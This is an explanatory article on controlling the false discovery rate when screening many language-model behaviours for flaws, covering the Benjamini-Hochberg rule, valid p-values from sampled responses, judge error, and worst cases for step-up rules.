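# Controlling the false discovery rate when screening many model behaviours for flaws, and whether the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for other thresholding rules

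## What the false discovery rate is and how the Benjamini-Hochberg rule controls it

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a study reports as findings when it runs many statistical tests. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR and a short rule for keeping it below a chosen level. The FDR is now a standard criterion in fields that run very many tests, such as genomics and brain imaging. People who screen AI models for flaws now have the same problem. They run thousands of tests, most of them probably on behaviour that is fine, and have to decide which alarming results to believe.

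Suppose a team tests 5,000 behaviours of a language model. Each test, or probe, draws many responses of one kind, scores them for a flaw and condenses the scores into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the flaw is present. When the flaw is absent, the p-value falls below 0.01 about one time in a hundred. If the team flags every result below 0.01 and the model has none of the 5,000 flaws, the team will get about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 false alarms. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which 60 tests at a cut-off of 0.05 yield about three false findings by chance.

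When some behaviours are flawed, the list mixes real flaws with these false alarms. If 100 of the 5,000 behaviours are flawed and the probes catch 80 of those, the list has about 129 entries, of which 38% are false. If only 20 are flawed and the probes catch every one, about 71% of the list is false. The cut-off is 0.01 in both cases, so the team cannot tell from the cut-off alone how much of its list is false.

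Without a proper rule, the share of false findings can be very high. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing heuristic methods in which a large language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. It checked the reported patterns against fresh samples and found FDRs from roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

### Two ways to count errors

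A null hypothesis is the claim that a behaviour has no flaw, stated precisely enough to test against data. Madras and colleagues give the example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. Because this claim is about a rate, a single long summary does not refute it. A screen of m behaviours has m null hypotheses, of which m0 are true (no flaw) and the remaining m1 = m − m0 are false (a real flaw). Flagging a behaviour means rejecting its null hypothesis, and rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false discovery.

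Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a value at or below c is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. If that chance is exactly c for every c, the p-value is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A tiny p-value therefore means little until one knows how many others the team looked at. Zhang (2026), in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, considers 20,000 genes with no effect. If the tests are independent, the smallest of their p-values will be 0.00001 or less about 18% of the time.

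The older remedy limits the familywise error rate, which is the chance of making any false discovery. For m independent true nulls and a cut-off c, that chance is 1 − (1 − c)^m. With 5,000 probes and a cut-off of 0.01, it is practically 1. The Bonferroni correction keeps it to at most a chosen level α by comparing every p-value with α/m. Each true null then has at most an α/m chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up to at most α, whether or not the tests are independent. But at α = 0.1 and m = 5,000 the cut-off is 0.00002, and a moderate flaw will rarely produce a p-value that small unless its probe draws a great many responses.

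The FDR relaxes the demand. Let R be the number of flagged behaviours and V the number of false discoveries among them. The false discovery proportion (FDP) of a single run is

FDP = V / max(R, 1),

so a run that flags nothing has an FDP of 0. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP over repeated runs.

The FDR averages the error over all runs, counting those that flag nothing as zero. If a model has no flaws, any non-empty list is 100% false, so the FDR equals the chance of flagging anything at all. Benjamini and Hochberg considered a stricter criterion, the average error among non-empty lists only, but dropped it because no rule that ever flags anything could keep it low for a flawless model. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a study of automated failure audits, describes 50,000 shuffles of a model's errors, which removed any real connection between question labels and failure. On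 LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the audit still made a discovery in 22.6% of shuffles with 100 decoys for calibration, and in 9.8% with 1,000. Every such discovery is false, so these percentages are also FDRs.

The FDR cannot exceed the familywise error rate, because the FDP is at most 1 and is above 0 only in runs with at least one false discovery. Bonferroni therefore also controls the FDR, but it is stricter than FDR control requires. The choice between controlling the FDR and using Bonferroni depends on how a team will use the results. Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind uses such as screening chemicals for drug development, where researchers want many candidates but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. A red team that re-tests whatever it flags is in a similar position and can tolerate one false lead in ten. If even one false accusation would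 be harmful, Bonferroni is the better fit.

An FDR of 0.1 is an average over runs, so the share of false findings in any one list can be higher, as Zhang stresses. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound of 0.1/0.5, or 20%, on the chance that half or more of a list is false. The FDR also ignores missed flaws, so a rule that never flags anything has a perfect FDR of 0.

### The rule, worked by hand

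The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule at level α has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with the critical value αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its critical value, and flag the behaviours with the k smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

Statisticians call this a step-up rule. The search starts at the largest p-value and stops at the first one that meets its critical value.

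Take ten probes and α = 0.1, so that the critical values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

| Rank k | p-value | Critical value αk/m | Meets it? | m × p-value / k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.03 | yes | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.05 | yes | 0.084 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.06 | no | 0.107 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.07 | no | 0.106 |
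| 8 | 0.205 | 0.08 | no | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.212 | 0.09 | no | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.10 | no | 0.500 |

The largest rank whose p-value is at or below its critical value is 5, so BH flags the five behaviours with the smallest p-values. The fourth is flagged even though its p-value of 0.041 is above its critical value of 0.04. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.1/10 = 0.01 and flags two.

The last column shows why the rule flags the fourth behaviour. Suppose the team applies one cut-off t to all ten probes. If every null were true, about m × t p-values would fall below t by chance. Dividing that number by the number actually flagged gives a rough estimate, usually too high, of the share of flags that are false. At t = 0.041 the team flags four behaviours against 0.41 expected by chance, an estimate of 10.3%. Raising t to 0.042 adds a fifth flag but only 0.01 to the number expected by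 chance, so the estimate drops to 8.4%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule always flags as many results as possible while keeping this estimate at or below α.

The list can also be sensitive to α. In the example, the sixth and seventh p-values only just fail, and at α = 0.106 the rule would flag seven behaviours instead of five. A team that tries several values of α and keeps the list it likes best loses the guarantee, so it should fix α before looking at the p-values.

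Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their rule with a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni found three significant differences and BH found four. The fourth was the reduction in deaths, whose p-value of 0.0095 was below BH's cut-off of 0.013. The gap is wider in larger screens that flag more behaviours. If BH flags 100 of 5,000 behaviours at α = 0.1, its effective cut-off is 0.002, a hundred times Bonferroni's. In one of the 1995 simulations, with 32 tests that all had real effects of varying size, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%.

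### What the theorem guarantees

For independent tests, Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the FDR of their rule is at most αm0/m, whatever the real effects look like. Later work sharpened this. The 1995 proof gave only the upper bound, as Finner, Dickhaus and Roters (2009), in *On the false discovery rate and an asymptotically optimal rejection curve*, point out. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, showed that for independent, continuous test statistics the bound is the exact value:

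FDR = αm0/m.

With α = 0.1 and 4,900 true nulls among 5,000 behaviours, BH gives an FDR of 0.098. If half the behaviours are flawed, the FDR is 0.05, half of what the team allowed.

The p-values of the true nulls must be uniform, independent of one another and independent of the p-values of the real flaws. Barber and Samworth (2026) note in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* that the p-values of the real flaws may be correlated with one another in any way. If the null p-values are valid but can take only a few distinct values, as happens with counts from a small number of responses, the FDR can be lower than αm0/m but not higher. Some forms of correlation involving the true nulls can push the FDR above α.

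The strength of the flaws does not appear in the formula. Benjamini and Yekutieli called this the surprising part of their theorem, but an example with two probes helps explain it. One probe tests a true null and the other tests a real flaw, and the critical values are α/2 and α. Suppose first that the flaw is so strong that its p-value is 0, so BH always flags it. BH also flags the true null if its p-value is at most α, which happens with probability α, and then half of the flagged results are false discoveries. The FDR is therefore α × 1/2.

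Now suppose the flaw is so faint that its p-value is uniform too. If the two p-values are independent, BH flags at least one probe with probability exactly α. Nothing distinguishes the two probes, so when BH flags anything, on average half of it is false, and the FDR is α/2 again. But with a blatant flaw the team always gets a real finding, occasionally with a false one beside it, whereas with a faint flaw it nearly always gets an empty list, and any finding is as likely to be false as true. An FDR of 5% therefore doesn't tell the team what share of a typical non-empty list is false.

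For any number of probes m, each true null adds exactly α/m to the FDR, because BH's critical values grow in proportion to the number of probes flagged.

### Where the worst case lies, and how bad it is

A team does not know in advance how many flaws its model has or how clearly they will show, so a useful guarantee has to cover every possibility. Finner and colleagues define FDR control as keeping the highest FDR over all possible situations at or below α. A situation in which a rule reaches its highest error is called a least favourable configuration of that rule. Blanchard, Dickhaus and colleagues (2011) give the general definition in *On least favorable configurations for step-up-down tests* and explain its practical use. Once a team knows where the worst case lies, it can calculate or simulate the FDR there to bound the FDR everywhere else.

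The worst case for the FDR is hard to find because the FDR is the average of a ratio. Stronger flaws have smaller p-values, and under a rule like BH this lengthens the list of discoveries and loosens the effective cut-off, which lets in more false discoveries. But it also adds true discoveries to the list, which lowers the proportion that are false. The critical values determine which effect is larger.

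When the probes are independent and the null p-values are uniform, the two effects cancel exactly under BH. For a given m0, the FDR is αm0/m however strong the flaws are, so no single configuration is least favourable. If m0 can also vary, the FDR is highest, at α, when the model has no flaws. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the FDR is constant across flaw strengths only when the critical values are proportional to k. A team that uses other critical values, perhaps to be more lenient on long lists, has to work out the worst case again.

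It then has to establish which mix of flaws gives its rule the highest FDR, and whether the FDR at that mix exceeds α. Answering one question does not settle the other, as fixed cut-offs show. With independent probes, the number of false discoveries below a fixed cut-off does not depend on the flaws. Stronger flaws only add true discoveries, so for a given m0 the worst case (the least favourable configuration) is a set of flaws so faint that their p-values behave like those of true nulls. This holds for both the naive cut-off of 0.01 and Bonferroni's 0.00002. With 5,000 probes and 100 such flaws, the FDR is about 0.98 for the naive cut-off and about 0.093 for Bonferroni. At α = 0.1, Bonferroni therefore controls the FDR, while the naive cut-off has an FDR nearly ten times the promised level.

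## Turning probe results into valid p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule assumes its p-values are valid. If flawless behaviours get p-values that are too small, BH flags them, and the team cannot detect the error from the list of flagged behaviours. A red team has to compute its p-values from sampled responses, so most of the work of keeping the FDR down comes before choosing a threshold.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

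Large models do almost anything occasionally, so a team testing the null hypothesis "the model never does this" would flag nearly every behaviour. A more useful null hypothesis sets a tolerated rate, for example "at most 1% of responses to prompts of this kind are bad". The team calculates the p-value at exactly 1%, where a false alarm is most likely, so the p-value is also valid for every lower rate.

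The other common null is that the model does not differ from a reference model, such as the version before fine-tuning. Testing this null suits an audit of a change to the model, but it misses any flaw that both models share.

A test against a tolerated rate is one-sided, because only an excess of bad responses matters. When comparing two models, a difference in either direction may matter, and a two-sided test covers both but roughly doubles the p-value. The team has to choose between the two tests before looking at the results. If it first checks which model did worse and then runs a one-sided test in that direction, its real chance of a false alarm is about twice the nominal one.

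The number of responses also has to be fixed in advance, because sampling until the result looks bad breaks the guarantee. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values because classical p-values are often invalid when the decision to stop sampling depends on the data.

### Fifty responses per probe

Suppose each of 5,000 probes draws 50 different prompts of one kind and takes one response to each. The team tolerates a rate of 1% and sets α = 0.1. The exact binomial test gives x bad responses a p-value equal to the chance of x or more among 50 independent responses at a rate of 1%:

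p(x) = Σ C(50, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(50−j), summed over j from x to 50.

BH's first critical value is 0.1/5,000 = 0.00002. The third column below shows how many behaviours must have a p-value at least this small before BH flags them.

| Bad responses out of 50 | p-value | Behaviours needed | Chance that a flaw in 10% of responses gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | 4,472 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.0138 | 691 | 89% |
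| 4 | 0.0016 | 80 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.000146 | 8 | 57% |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 1 | 38% |

A lone flaw therefore needs six bad responses to be flagged. If eight behaviours have five or more, BH flags all eight, and if 80 have four or more, it flags all 80. Among 4,900 flawless behaviours with bad-response rates of exactly 1%, about eight will show four or more bad responses by chance, roughly the 10% of the 80 flagged behaviours that α allows.

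Sampling more responses per probe is a more direct way to detect a lone flaw. With 200 responses per probe instead of 50, the threshold is 11 flawed responses, or 5.5% of responses instead of 12%. A flaw that appears in 10% of responses then reaches the threshold 99% of the time instead of 38%. This requires a million responses in total instead of 250,000.

Comparing a model with a reference model takes even more data, because the reference model's rate is also uncertain. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of bad responses from both models and calculates how likely it is that so many of them would come from one model by chance. If the reference model gave no bad responses in 50, a lone flaw in the new model must produce 15 bad responses in 50 to be detected.

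### Why counts make the test conservative

No count in this example gives a p-value between 0.000011 and 0.000146. A behaviour with a rate of exactly 1% therefore meets the cut-off of 0.00002 with probability 0.000011, about half the probability for a uniform p-value. *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests* (2017) calls valid p-values of this kind super-uniform.

BH keeps its guarantee with discrete p-values but loses power. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) points out that BH's FDR may then be much smaller than αm0/m. In a flaw screen it will usually be even smaller, since most flawless behaviours probably have rates well under the tolerated 1%.

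One remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For five bad responses it is 0.000078 instead of 0.000146, so BH can flag such behaviours when there are four of them instead of eight. But mid-p-values are not strictly valid. For independent tests, *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) shows that the resulting FDR is at most 2αm0/m minus BH's FDR with ordinary p-values. If that ordinary FDR is 0.05, the bound in the example is 0.146, above the target of 0.1. *Improved q-values* cites a later proof that BH does control the FDR with two-sided mid-p-values from binomial and Fisher tests, but the proof does not cover the one-sided tests that a flaw screen needs.

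### When the judge makes mistakes

All this assumes that the bad responses were counted correctly. In a large screen, another model, called the judge, usually does the counting. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority label of human raters on 596 completions. The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, identified 97% of the harmful completions, but its precision was only 0.835. Together with its accuracy of 0.901, these figures imply that it marked about 16% of the harmless completions as harmful.

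With that judge, a behaviour whose true rate is 1% collects about eight marks in 50 responses and reaches the bar of six 87% of the time. BH would flag more than 4,000 of the 4,900 flawless behaviours. An error this large is easy to notice, because probes of harmless behaviour also collect many marks. The error is harder to notice with a judge that misses nothing and wrongly marks 1% of good responses, because the list of flags still looks plausible. Yet that judge raises the chance of six or more marks from 0.000011 to about 0.0005, more than 40 times the nominal value.

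Judges can also miss flaws. The other three judges in the comparison, all general-purpose language models, caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful completions. Missed flaws reduce power but do not make a p-value invalid.

A team can correct for known error rates. Let TPR be the share of bad responses that the judge marks and FPR the share of good ones that it marks. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, replace a tolerated rate r with

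r′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

and test the rate of marks against r′. For the HarmBench classifier, a tolerance of 1% becomes 16.8%, and the bar for a lone flaw rises from six marks to 22. A flaw would have to affect about a third of responses to have an even chance of being found, against about 12% with a perfect judge. Validity is recoverable, then, but a poor judge makes it expensive.

The team has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues add the uncertainty of those estimates to the test. They want to certify models, so their null hypothesis is that the failure rate is too high, and the correction lowers their threshold. In a flaw screen, the same correction raises the threshold. At a tolerance of 1%, nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the FPR. If people have labelled 200 good responses and the judge marked 16% of them, the standard error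 of the FPR is 2.6 percentage points, and drawing more responses per probe does not reduce it. Every probe also uses the same estimate, so an error in it moves all the p-values together. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this kind of correlation among p-values that share a calibration set.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, invert the formula to get a corrected rate, (share marked − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). In one of their examples, with a judge that errs on 30% of one kind of response and 10% of the other, about 200 labelled responses narrow the confidence interval to under ten percentage points. An interval of that width may be adequate for reporting overall accuracy, but it is much too wide to tell whether a flaw affects 1% of responses or 3%.

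The harder problem is that a judge does not have one error rate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right on 96% to 97% of all items but on only about 60% to 70% of the ambiguous ones. A probe on a borderline topic will thus have a far higher FPR than the calibration set suggests. Armstrong (2022), in *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests*, offers some comfort here: with very many weakly dependent tests, BH needs p-values that are valid only on average across the tests. (With a fixed number of tests this can fail, and Armstrong constructs an example in which it does.)

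But an FPR that is right on average does not produce p-values that are right on average. Suppose half the probes have an FPR of 0% and half have 2%. The average FPR is 1%, but the average chance of six marks is 0.00024, about 22 times what it would be if every probe had an FPR of 1%.

A simpler safeguard is to have people read the marked responses and count only those they confirm. If the readers raise no false alarms, the confirmed count cannot exceed the true count, so the original binomial test stays valid without any estimate of the judge's error rates. If the judge marks 1% or 2% of responses, the whole screen needs a few thousand human labels.

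### Repeated responses to one prompt

The binomial test is exact if the 50 responses come from 50 different prompts, but sampling five prompts ten times each can produce many false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 100 always triggers a certain flaw and the other 99 never do. The overall rate is 1%, so the null hypothesis is true. If any of the five prompts is a trigger, at least ten responses will be bad. That happens 4.9% of the time, while the chance of six or more bad responses is 0.0011% under the binomial model. Across 4,900 such behaviours, the team would get about 240 false alarms.

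The usual measure of this problem is the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. The losses in real evaluations are large:

- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, worth about 1,716 independent ones. Its published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, as the paper itself reports.
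- *Who Gets Named* (2026) had 2,400 responses to 120 prompts, worth 407.
- Asking the judge again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

The standard advice, which *GYROval* (2026) repeats, is to average the responses to each prompt, then calculate the uncertainty across prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does something equivalent by resampling whole groups of responses. These corrections need many prompts, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. For a new screen, drawing a new prompt for every response is easier. A team that already has repeated responses should check whether the bad ones come from one or two prompts.

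Repeated responses to the same prompt can count as separate observations, depending on what the team wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the team cares only about its five prompts, repeated responses are legitimate observations, and the binomial test is, if anything, too cautious. Repeats can also be valid in comparisons between models. When every model answers the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel out, so *Who Gets Named* tested its model comparisons by shuffling outcomes within each prompt and applied no design effect.

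A published safety result shows how counts of prompts can be confused with counts of responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can trigger harm. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so the rate at which users would encounter harm cannot be calculated.

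### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

A reviewer who reads 50 responses looking for anything odd is running many tests without counting them. If there are 1,000 possible oddities, each with a true rate of 1%, one or two of them will appear at least four times by chance. The reviewer notices one, writes it down as a hypothesis, and calculates a p-value of 0.0016 from the same 50 responses. The pattern will appear 0.5 times on average in 50 fresh responses.

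People usually discover this mistake when the effect collapses on new data. They can avoid it by using one set of responses to find hypotheses and another to test them. Madras and colleagues did this with the heuristic methods they examined, using half of the query budget for the search and half for fresh test queries. Choosing new hypotheses during testing requires other methods.

### A complete pipeline

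Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) combine most of these precautions in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compare a base model with a modified version and look for differences nobody specified beforehand.

They first group prompts on related topics into contexts and have both models respond to the same prompts. They then split each context by prompt into a construction set and a validation set, so that all responses to a prompt are in the same set. A strong language model reads 20 construction responses from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A cheaper model, the discriminator, then receives the hypothesis and one validation response at a time, with no label showing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the base model.

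If the hypothesis is useful, responses from the base model should score higher than those from the modified model. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, turns the scores into a p-value. The AUC measures the size of this difference. It is the chance that a random response from the base model outscores a random one from the modified model, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pope and colleagues apply BH at 0.05 to all hypotheses from one collection of prompts.

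In this design, a discriminator's mistakes reduce power but do not create false alarms, because even a very poor discriminator gives both models the same distribution of scores if they respond alike. The choice of discriminator still affects how much the audit finds. For one intervention, three discriminators validated 29, 14 and 17 hypotheses on average.

Pope and colleagues first planted known differences by giving a Gemini model a prompt describing one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone interested in acquiring power. They compared it with the same model without the persona, using 35 contexts on other subjects for each persona, and ran the experiment four times. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the planted persona, and on average 65% of contexts produced such a hypothesis. This share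 ranged from 88% for a desire to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a persona the model rarely acted out.

These results measure power. The persona changed the model's responses almost everywhere, so there were hardly any true nulls to flag by mistake, and the experiment cannot show whether the FDR stays under 5%. The p-value tests whether a hypothesis helps the discriminator tell the models apart, and a hypothesis can do that without naming the actual cause. About a third of contexts produced no hypothesis that named it.

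Pope and colleagues then audited three real interventions. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets. The prompts came from Persona (statements about traits and beliefs), BOLD (sentence openings from Wikipedia) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Intervention | Persona, 135 hypotheses | BOLD, 50 hypotheses | TruthfulQA, 15 hypotheses |
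|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41.0 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 (0.588) | 0.67 (0.578) |

The edited model's standard Persona scores, which use only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", barely changed. In free text, however, the model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the USSR, probably because one of the ten edits had inserted Tirana, the Albanian capital, as an answer. On the BOLD prompts, the model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong. On Persona, none of the 135 hypotheses tested in each of its three runs passed, which is the closest these results come to a check on false alarms.

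The first row also shows that BH accepts a lower AUC when many differences appear together. With 120 scored responses per hypothesis, a single discovery among the 135 hypotheses would have needed an AUC of about 0.68. Because 108 passed, the weakest of them needed only 0.593.

The TruthfulQA column warrants more caution. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues drew 20 to 100 responses to each. The repeats cause no problem if the models respond identically to every question, but a difference confined to a few questions can be mistaken for a difference across the whole context.

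### What an unflagged behaviour still allows

The FDR does not count missed flaws. If a lone flaw affects 5% of responses, the 50-response screen misses it about 96% of the time. Even a probe with no bad responses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of bad responses of up to 5.8%.

Kaur's paper works out how much a clean result can prove. It compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

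[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run on it cuts the odds about fourteenfold, which is substantial evidence of safety. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, a clean run cuts the odds only to 0.77 of their previous value, and a model with this rate would have a clean run 59% of the time. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds.

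The meaning of a single harmful response also depends on the elevated rate. With 520 prompts, one harmful response is stronger evidence than none when that rate is below 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, it favours the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate would produce more than one on average.

These figures depend on comparing p with p/2, and on harm rates that Kaur assumes because laboratories have published few. They also apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

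When red teamers adapt each attempt to the last response, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. Its value depends on how well it separates unsafe models from safe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is about as informative as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would be less informative than that one. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result.

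## When strong flaws or weak flaws are the worst case for a step-up rule

A team with valid p-values may still want critical values other than BH's, either to flag every very small p-value no matter what else the screen finds or to be more lenient with a model that already has dozens of flaws. BH's critical values keep the FDR at αm0/m however strong the flaws are, and either change loses this property. For independent probes, a single formula gives the FDR of any step-up rule, and we can use it to determine whether strong or weak flaws are the worst case.

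### The FDR of any step-up rule

Let t_1 ≤ t_2 ≤ … ≤ t_m be the critical values. Pick one true null, replace its p-value with 0, and let R be the number of behaviours the rule flags after this change. R is at least 1, because the rule always flags a p-value of 0. The derivation rests on two facts about R:

- The rule flags this null in the real data exactly when the null's real p-value is at most t_R.
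- When that happens, the rule flags R behaviours in the real data too. The null's p-value was already below the cut-off, so moving it to 0 leaves the number of p-values below that cut-off, or below any higher one, as it was.

The ten-probe example from the first section shows this. BH at α = 0.1 flagged five behaviours, and the sixth p-value, 0.064, was just above its critical value of 0.06. If 0.064 is replaced with 0, the sixth-smallest p-value becomes 0.042 and BH flags six behaviours, so R = 6 and t_R = 0.06. The probe's actual p-value of 0.064 was too high for it to be flagged, because it needed to be 0.06 or less.

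R depends only on the other m − 1 p-values. If the probes are independent, R therefore carries no information about the null's own p-value, which is uniform. Given R, the rule flags the null with probability t_R, and the null then makes up 1/R of the list. On average it adds E[t_R/R] to the false discovery proportion. All m0 true nulls add the same amount, so

FDR = m0 × E[t_R/R].

Benjamini and Yekutieli derived this formula in different notation. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) uses the technique of replacing one p-value with 0 for BH, and *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence* (Heesen and Janssen, 2014) uses it for general critical values.

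For BH, t_k/k equals α/m for every k. The average of a constant is that constant, so the FDR is αm0/m.

Wang also gives an older proof, due to Storey, which shows why the direction of the search matters. Suppose a cut-off t slides down from 1 towards 0. A null p-value below t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, so as t falls, the number of null p-values below it shrinks in proportion to t on average, and that number divided by t keeps the same average, m0. A step-up search starts from the largest p-value and decides when to stop using only what it has already passed, which cannot change that average. At BH's stopping point the cut-off is αR/m, with R now the number flagged, so the average of V/R is αm0/m. A search that starts from the smallest p-value lacks this property, so such rules need other arguments.

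### Why the ratio t_k/k decides

Stronger flaws can increase R, the number of flagged behaviours, but never reduce it. If the ratio t_k/k, the cut-off per flagged behaviour, grows with k, a larger R raises the average ratio and therefore the FDR, while if the ratio shrinks with k, a larger R lowers both.

This is Theorem 5.3 of Benjamini and Yekutieli. For independent probes, uniform null p-values and a given m0:

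- If t_k/k never falls as k grows, stronger flaws raise the FDR or leave it unchanged. The worst case is the Dirac-uniform configuration, in which every real flaw has a p-value of 0.
- If t_k/k never rises as k grows, stronger flaws lower the FDR or leave it unchanged. The worst case is a set of flaws that the rule cannot detect.

BH satisfies both conditions because its ratio is constant. The theorem does not cover a rule whose ratio rises and then falls, so such a rule needs its own calculation.

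The theorem takes only a few lines for the first section's pair of probes, one testing a true null and the other a real flaw. Let F(x) be the probability that the flaw's p-value is at most x.

If the flaw's p-value is at most t_2, which has probability F(t_2), the rule flags the null whenever the null's p-value is also at most t_2. The list then has two entries, one of them false. If the flaw's p-value is above t_2, the rule can flag the null only on its own, which requires a p-value of at most t_1, and the whole list is then false. Adding the two cases gives

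FDR = t_1 × (1 − F(t_2)) + (t_2/2) × F(t_2).

As the flaw grows stronger, F(t_2) rises from 0 to 1 and the FDR changes linearly with it, from t_1 to t_2/2. Stronger flaws therefore raise the FDR exactly when t_2/2 is larger than t_1. BH at α = 0.1 has critical values 0.05 and 0.1, so its FDR stays at 0.05 however strong the flaw is. With critical values 0.05 and 0.2, the FDR rises from 0.05 to 0.1 as the flaw grows stronger. With 0.05 for both, it falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

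### What the two extremes look like in a screen

A blatant flaw can have a p-value very close to exactly 0. If all 50 responses to a probe are bad and the tolerated rate is 1%, the binomial p-value is 10^−100. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) describes the Dirac-uniform configuration as the limit in which the number of observations per test grows while the number of tests stays fixed. Collecting more responses per probe therefore brings a screen closer to this configuration.

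The same survey points out that the true nulls are perfectly separated from the real effects in this configuration. The sorted p-values start with a block of zeros, followed by a gap. A step-up rule computes its cut-off from the length of the list, without using the gap, and flags everything below the cut-off, including any true nulls.

For a falling ratio, the worst case depends on how weak a flaw can be, as Roquain and Villers (2010) show in *Exact calculations for false discovery proportion with application to least favorable configurations*. If flaws may have any p-values, the worst case is a flaw that the rule never flags. If a flaw's p-value is always at least as likely to be small as a true null's, the worst case is a flaw whose p-value is uniform. A flaw that the rule never flags can occur in practice, because if the judge never marks a certain kind of bad response, the count for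 that probe is always 0 and the p-value is always 1.

Under BH, the strength of the flaws still affects how much the false discovery proportion varies from run to run. Roquain and Villers calculated this variance exactly, in a model where each behaviour is flawless with a fixed probability. The variance is smallest when flaws are obvious and largest when they are undetectable. For 1,000 probes, α = 0.1 and a 90% chance that each behaviour is flawless, the standard deviation is about 0.03 if the flaws are obvious and 0.28 if their p-values are distributed like those of true nulls. The FDR is 0.09 in both cases.

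Moderately strong flaws fall in between. In one example with 1,000 tests, about 32 of which have real effects, BH at α = 0.05 has a false discovery proportion above 0.10 in about 17% of runs.

### Rule A: always flag very small p-values

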